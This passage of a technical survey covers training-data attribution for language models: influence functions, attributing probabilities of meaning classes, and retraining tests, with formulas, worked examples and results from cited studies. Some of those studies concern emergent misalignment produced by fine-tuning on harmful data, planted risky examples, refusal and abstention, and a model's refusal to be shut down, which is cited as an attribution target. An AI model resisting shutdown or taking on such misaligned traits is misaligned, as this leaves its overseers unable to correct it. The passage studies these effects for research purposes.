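Other experiments found influences that shared words can't explain. Grosse and colleagues saw the same contrast between small and large models for a word problem about selling clips as in their shutdown example. An influential passage for the small model was about the clips that secure a lift, while one for the large model contained a calculation of an average number of friends.

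Translation is a stronger test because it changes nearly every token. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown refusal and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange. This influence was negligible for the 810-million-parameter model and grew with model size. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), presents the result as a particularly striking example of how generalisation changes with scale.

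The same researchers also found a clear limit, in that two sentences with the same meaning can have very different influences if their word order differs. They invented a president of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, wrote sentences about him, and measured how strongly each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came after the description of the office. If the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

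*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. In three of four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another of the same kind with different numbers. Factual questions showed no such pattern. The 500 most influential documents for each factual question contained the answer for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they occurred elsewhere in the five million documents.

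Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from documents rather than look up answers. But each measurement was the log-probability of one completion, including its intermediate steps. Answers to similar questions tend to follow a template, such as "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", so shared phrasing could explain part of the correlation. Shared phrasing is less likely to explain why, when the question was to calculate the slope of a line, the top hundred or so documents often included a method for doing so, written as code or as mathematics.

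The grammar experiment of Dai and colleagues controls for wording more tightly. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so much of their effect on the gradient should cancel, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the effect of the words that differ. The influential sentences had only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much vocabulary overlap with the test sentences as random sentences did, but they met some or all of the structural conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. The retraining experiment supports this result, since removing these sentences did more damage than removing sentences chosen for their shared vocabulary.

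The experiment measures a contrast between two sets of strings, much like the log-odds of a class, so it is encouraging for class attribution. But grammar is a matter of form. The experiment shows that gradients can reflect more than particular words, but it does not show that they capture what a sentence means.

A comparison of twelve attribution methods by Schoenegger and Roth also suggests that gradients pick up something between wording and meaning. The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings, which represent what a text is about. In the 60 comparisons that the researchers inspected by hand, the examples that gradients treated as similar often seemed to share a structure or a way of responding, but few keywords. Some of these groups included both refusals of unsafe requests and statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Someone attributing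 a refusal might therefore find documents that influence how the model declines to answer in general.

### Matching a paraphrase to its original

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether gradients can match a paraphrase to its original. They used 988 prompts and responses from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both. They compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of the original and four other training examples with similar vocabulary. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time.

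They then paraphrased only the prompt and had the fine-tuned model write its own response. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Using gradients from only a subset of the model's components raised it to about 36%, but they chose that subset by its accuracy on this task.

The first result conflicts less with Kim and colleagues' findings than it appears to, because a gradient can identify a particular long text and still be dominated by format when the answers are short. A paraphrase of a response several hundred tokens long usually keeps the names, the order of the points and the layout, so it preserves much of the form as well as the content. Kim and colleagues changed the form completely and compared different questions.

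The second result is harder to interpret because a small model's new response may make different points from the original, in which case the original need not be the most influential example. Nobody checked whether the two responses meant the same thing, so the failure could be due to content, wording or both. The failure still matters for class attribution, which always uses responses the model has written. Accuracy on another model's paraphrases is weak evidence of how well gradients trace the model's own responses.

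The experiment also complicates the case for using the middle layers. These layers were the least accurate for the model's own responses, but Gu and colleagues found them the most stable under rewording, and Grosse and colleagues found them the most abstract. A layer that is insensitive to wording may lose the details needed to identify one particular example.

### What the class measurement should change

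The formulas for the class probability imply that adding up the probabilities of different phrasings should remove some of this sensitivity to format. This is a prediction, not a finding. Suppose a model gives either a right or a wrong answer, each in a short or a long form. Each form of the right answer has probability 0.3, and each form of the wrong answer has probability 0.2. One training document encourages brevity and raises the logits of both short forms at a rate of 1. Another supports the right answer and raises the logits of both right forms at the same rate.

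The rates are calculated as in the earlier example with four completions. The average push to subtract is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for the brevity document and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the other.

| Rate of change of | Document that encourages brevity | Document that supports the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ of the short right answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $\log p$ of the long right answer | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| $\log P(C)$ for the right answer | 0 | 0.4 |

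Attributing the probability of the short right answer ranks the brevity document first. Class attribution gives it no influence, because the short form's gain in probability cancels the long form's loss. With a limited sample, the cancellation is only approximate. If 25 sampled completions give the right answer, the estimated influence has a standard error of 0.1.

The cancellation depends on right and wrong answers being short equally often. In general, a push of 1 on all short forms changes the log-probability of the class at the rate

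$$\frac{d \log P(C)}{dt} = P(\text{short} \mid C) - P(\text{short})$$

where $t$ is the size of the push. Suppose the short and long right answers instead have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the short and long wrong answers have 0.1 and 0.3. Then five sixths of the right answers are short, compared with 60% of all answers, and the brevity document has an influence of 0.23 on the class. This is not an error, since encouraging brevity really would make the right answer more frequent in this model. But a researcher looking for the source of a fact would find a document that teaches a style. If a model apologised in every refusal and at no other time, the class measurement could not separate apologising from refusing.

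If the prompt demands a one-letter reply, class attribution and fixed-string attribution are the same, so any alignment by format like what Kim and colleagues found would remain.

Format also affects the training gradients. A quiz and an encyclopaedia entry may state the same fact but have very different gradients. Rescaling gradients to a standard length can make this worse. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in the direction that raises the probability of the fact. The entry's gradient has no other component, but the quiz's also has a component of 3 in an unrelated direction from its format. After both are rescaled to length 1, the useful component is still 1 for the entry but only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, for the quiz. The quiz would then rank well below the entry even if the measurement gradient were free of format.

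A modified version of CATT could test the prediction. The model would answer questions about the invented facts in its own words, and the training data would include documents that share the form of its answers but state none of the relevant facts. A researcher could then rank the documents once by their influence on a single sampled answer and once by their influence on the class. If right and wrong answers come in the same mix of forms, the irrelevant documents should rank lower in the second ranking.

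## Retraining tests

An attribution score predicts how changing the training data would change a model's behaviour, so the direct way to check it is to make that change, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Studies seem to have done this only for quantities other than the probability of a meaning class, but their results show what a test for that probability would need and how it could mislead.

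### Testing a predicted change

A test for one prompt and one meaning could follow these steps.

1. Rank the training documents by their influence on the log-odds of the class, and choose a set to remove, such as the top 100.
2. Calculate the change that the influences predict.
3. Retrain without those documents. For comparison, also retrain on all the data and on data that lack a random set of the same size.
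4. Sample new completions from every retrained model, with the same prompt and sampling settings, and have the same frozen judge mark them.
5. Compare the observed change in $P(C)$ with the predicted one.

Removing one document from a training set of $N$ changes a measurement $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/N$, so the prediction for a set $S$ is

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in S} I_f(z)$$

Suppose a model was fine-tuned on 10,000 documents and gives an answer with probability 0.60. If the top 100 documents have an average influence of 40 on the log-odds, removing them should lower the log-odds by 100 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.4, from 0.405 to 0.005. The predicted probability is then 0.50.

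A single removal tests only the top of the ranking. To test the scores more broadly, researchers remove many random subsets and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes, which is called the linear datamodelling score. To test whether class attribution improves on fixed-string attribution, a researcher could remove the top 100 documents for one sampled completion. If the wording term matters, this should substantially lower that completion's log-probability, but it should lower $P(C)$ less than removing the documents chosen for the class does.

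*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* runs the fixed-string version of this test. It removes the samples ranked highest for one generated sentence, retrains from scratch with all other settings unchanged, and measures the likelihood of that sentence. A test of class attribution would replace the likelihood measurement with sampling outputs from the retrained model and judging whether each one expresses the meaning.

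If the same judge is used throughout and always misses certain phrasings, its error will appear in both the attribution and the retraining result, so the two will agree and both be wrong. A person should therefore check some of the judge's verdicts on completions from both the original and the retrained models.

### How many samples the comparison takes

With $P(C) = 0.6$, a sample of 100 completions gives a standard error of about 0.05, which is enough to describe one model but not to detect a small difference between two. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a test that reports a difference in only 5% of cases where there is none. For probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, this requires

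$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[P_1(1-P_1) + P_2(1-P_2)\big]}{(P_1 - P_2)^2}$$

samples from each model.

| Change in $P(C)$ | Samples needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.50 | about 390 |
| 0.60 to 0.55 | about 1,500 |
| 0.60 to 0.59 | about 38,000 |
| 0.60 to 0.599 | about 3.8 million |

In the example above, removing all 100 documents changes $P(C)$ by 0.10, but removing one would change it by only about 0.001. Testing the group takes a few hundred completions, while testing a single document takes millions.

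A researcher with access to both models' probabilities can use fewer samples by reusing completions from the original model. Let $w(y)$ be the probability of a completion under the retrained model divided by its probability under the original. The average of $(w(y)-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}$ over samples from the original model is an unbiased estimate of the change in $P(C)$. If the ratios within the class typically differ from 1 by 0.2, about 1,900 samples are enough to detect a change of 0.01. This is importance sampling with the original model as the proposal, so it has the limits described earlier and may save few or no samples on long answers.

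### One dataset, many models

These calculations treat each model as fixed. But training starts from random parameters or processes the data in a random order, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe each run as one draw from a distribution of models. The difference between one original and one retrained model therefore combines the effect of removing the documents with random variation from both runs.

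Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $P(C)$ across training runs on the same data. With $m$ independent runs on each dataset and $n$ completions from each run, the variance of the estimated change is approximately

$$\frac{2}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{P(1-P)}{n}\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.05 and $P(C)$ is 0.6, sampling and training add about equal variance at 100 completions per run. At 1,000 completions, sampling adds only a tenth as much variance as training, so further samples barely help. Even with unlimited samples, detecting a change of 0.01 would take about 390 runs on each dataset, while detecting a change of 0.10 would take four or five. Results across Nautiyal's three seeds ranged from 40% to 100%, which suggests that the true $\tau$ could be much higher than the assumed 0.05.

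Pairing the runs reduces this noise. The researcher trains one model on the full data and one on the reduced data, with the same initial parameters and data order, then compares the two. If the paired values of $P(C)$ have a correlation of 0.9, 39 pairs measure the difference as precisely as 390 pairs of independent runs. However, removing a document can shift every later batch, so the two runs no longer share the same data order. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compact way to store gradients for attribution, describes how to prevent this by removing the document from its batch without replacing it and keeping all the other batches the same.

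*LoRIF* used this design to test the removal of single examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on the full set and on the set without each of 50 randomly chosen sequences, using 50 seeds for each, for a total of 2,550 training runs. For an average test text, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.40 for the new method and 0.36 for an existing one. Influence estimates can therefore partly predict the effects of single removals, but measuring this took 50 seeds per removal even with a tiny dataset and a small model.

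Low correlations in such tests led some researchers to conclude that influence functions can't predict the effect of removing one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the effect is often too small to see against the randomness of training. They also point out that removing an example can change how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression problem, removing one training point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions of different runs much more spread out. Similarly, removing a document could leave the average $P(C)$ at 0.6 but widen the range across runs from 0.5–0.7 to 0.2–0.9, and a test that measures only the average would find no influence.

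### Why groups are better than single documents

Removing a group causes a larger change, which is easier to separate from both kinds of noise. It also reveals the effect of redundant sources. In the earlier Shapley example with two sources of the same fact, removing either one alone lowers the answer's probability by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.5.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how strong this effect can be. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. For each record, they compared the loss of models trained on it with that of models that were not. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on it by an average of 1.41, compared with 0.50 for records with four near-duplicates, which differed from the original answer by one token.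 Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average overlap score of 0.36 compared with 0.07, so the answers they had learned better depended less on any single record.

Near-duplicates that differ by one token are easy to find and remove together. Paraphrases and independent reports of the same fact are harder to find, and the researcher could use the attribution ranking to group them. But a ranking built from single-document influences may place redundant sources too low, as the example with two sources suggests. It would help to also test a group of documents that a person or a search program has selected because they state the answer.

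Large removals can make the whole model worse. In another *LoRIF* experiment, removing the top-ranked 25% of a training corpus raised perplexity on the test texts by about 13 points. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Part of that rise came from shorter training, since the model made the same number of passes through less data. The random sets in step 3 control for this, because removing them shortens training by the same amount.

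Another check needs less compute because it avoids retraining. The researcher trains the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked documents and measures the change. In the *LoRIF* experiments on the small GPT-2 model, gradient methods with better linear datamodelling scores also did better on this check. For class attribution, the model before and after the step would be so similar that reusing completions should work well. But the extra step only shows what the documents would teach the model now, so it can't establish what the model would have learned without them.

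### Attributing one quantity and testing another

*Concept Influence* describes a retraining test that uses a judge to score sampled answers, as a test of class attribution would. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on four datasets containing, respectively, biased opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Training on narrow data of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A language model scored the answers to such questions from 0 to 100 for either "evil" or flattery. The researchers then ranked the training examples with four methods, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the models and judged new answers.

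The test measures an average judge score, but none of the methods attributes that score. The influence-function method takes the fine-tuned model's one or five highest-scoring answers and attributes the loss on those exact texts. Concept Influence, the new method, attributes the strength of an internal direction, a pattern of activity in one layer that is associated with the trait. The other two methods measure how strongly each training example activates that direction, without estimating the effect of training. One of them also subtracts the activation produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt.

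Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the most influential 10–20% of examples could produce a model with a higher "evil" score than training on all of them. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Gradient-free methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but they were less reliable on the mathematics data, where the simplest of them sometimes failed completely.

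These results support the idea that a few example strings represent a general behaviour poorly. They don't show that the attributed quantity should match the tested one exactly, because an internal direction is not the probability of any answer. The direction may have worked better because it captures the trait with less noise than five texts do. The ranking of the methods also changed on ordinary conversation data, where only 2–3% of the examples were toxic and the simplest method gave the best trade-off. With 5% of the data, that method matched the full dataset's instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

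The missing comparison would need little new work. The researchers already had sampled answers and judge scores, so they could have weighted every answer's gradient by its score instead of using only the top few answers. That would attribute the expected judge score, which is what the retraining test measures. Comparing this method with the other four would show whether attributing exactly the measured quantity helps.

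### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

A person who checks an attribution by reading the top documents will probably look for ones that state the answer. Retraining can lead to a very different conclusion. Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, a dataset of 1.56 million short training examples, annotated to show which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model and chose 50 facts it had learned, which were stated in 11,522 training examples. Each attribution method then chose the same number of examples to remove, about 0.7% of the data, and the researchers retrained the model with up to eight seeds.

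| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| Chosen by keyword search | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by the method of Grosse and colleagues | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by the same method, with log-odds | 27% | 44 |

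Removing every example that stated the facts lowered accuracy less than removing a set that contained about a quarter of those examples. Yu and colleagues found that some high-ranked examples teach the usual answers for a type of question. For a question about someone's native language, these might be sentences that link French names with French. Accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell, by 15 points for the set in the last row, while accuracy on facts of other types barely changed.

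A test of class attribution should also measure $P(C)$ for related prompts. If removing the top documents for the Darwin question makes the model worse at naming the author of any book, the attribution has found documents that help the model name authors in general. Those documents do influence the class probability, but they are not what someone looking for the source of the fact about Darwin wants to find.

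The log-odds results are also somewhat surprising. Like CATT, these scores don't estimate the effect of giving a document less weight, yet they identified more damaging removals than the standard scores did. Errors elsewhere in the influence formula may be large enough that a less faithful score works better.

Yu and colleagues also show why the comparison needs a model retrained on all the data. They had selected the 50 facts because the original model answered them correctly, but models retrained on the complete data with new seeds averaged only 86% accuracy on them. A comparison with the original model would have counted the missing 14 points as an effect of the removals. The same error would affect $P(C)$ if a researcher chose prompts because one model answered them in a particular way unusually often.

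### Deleting examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the same influential examples. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on the average log-likelihood of 300 fixed abstaining responses, and selected 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking. They then retrained four models with one to seven billion parameters. In different runs they deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with ones that abstained or answered. They kept the data order fixed and tested how often the models abstained on new unanswerable questions.

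Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them had large effects in the intended direction, usually much larger than rewriting random examples. The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. The table gives the seven-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a test where a higher score means safer behaviour. The model trained on unmodified data scored 0.841.

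| Change to the examples | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the score. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of exactly these two interventions, so the results count against the predictions. Rewriting the examples had a strong effect, but this doesn't support the predictions, since a rewritten example teaches the model something new. As Luo and colleagues argue, the effect shows that the ranking finds useful examples to intervene on.

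Rewriting could still test influence estimates if the researcher predicted its effect separately. Replacing a document $z$ with $z'$ removes one and adds the other, so the predicted change is $(I_f(z') - I_f(z))/N$. Luo and colleagues calculated the influence of the rewritten examples and found that many formerly harmful ones became helpful. A researcher could go further and compare the size of the predicted change with that of the observed change.

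Part of the failure may also come from attributing one quantity and testing another. The test measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, which is close to its average probability of abstaining in any wording. The influence scores, however, were for 300 particular responses, so they reflected wording as well as content. Attributing the probability of abstaining in any wording might better predict the effects of deleting training data, but nobody seems to have tried it.

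Deletion may also fail because the model can learn the same behaviour from the remaining data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples according to several attribution methods and had a model judge new answers. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the phrase less common. Most of the behaviours also appeared after training on coding problems alone, so the model had probably acquired them before fine-tuning. Refusal was the main exception, and removing the right examples reduced it.

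If a behaviour comes from earlier training, removing fine-tuning examples can't eliminate it, however well they are ranked. Rosser and Lee therefore also ran a test with a known cause, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing all the risky examples reduced this to zero, and so did removing 6,000 examples chosen by a language model that read each one. Removing the examples selected by Grosse and colleagues' method reduced it only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for random removal, although 71% of the selected examples were risky. A test of class attribution could include a known cause in the same way, by planting an answer in the training data. If removing the planted source lowers $P(C)$ but removing the top-ranked documents does not, the ranking is at fault.
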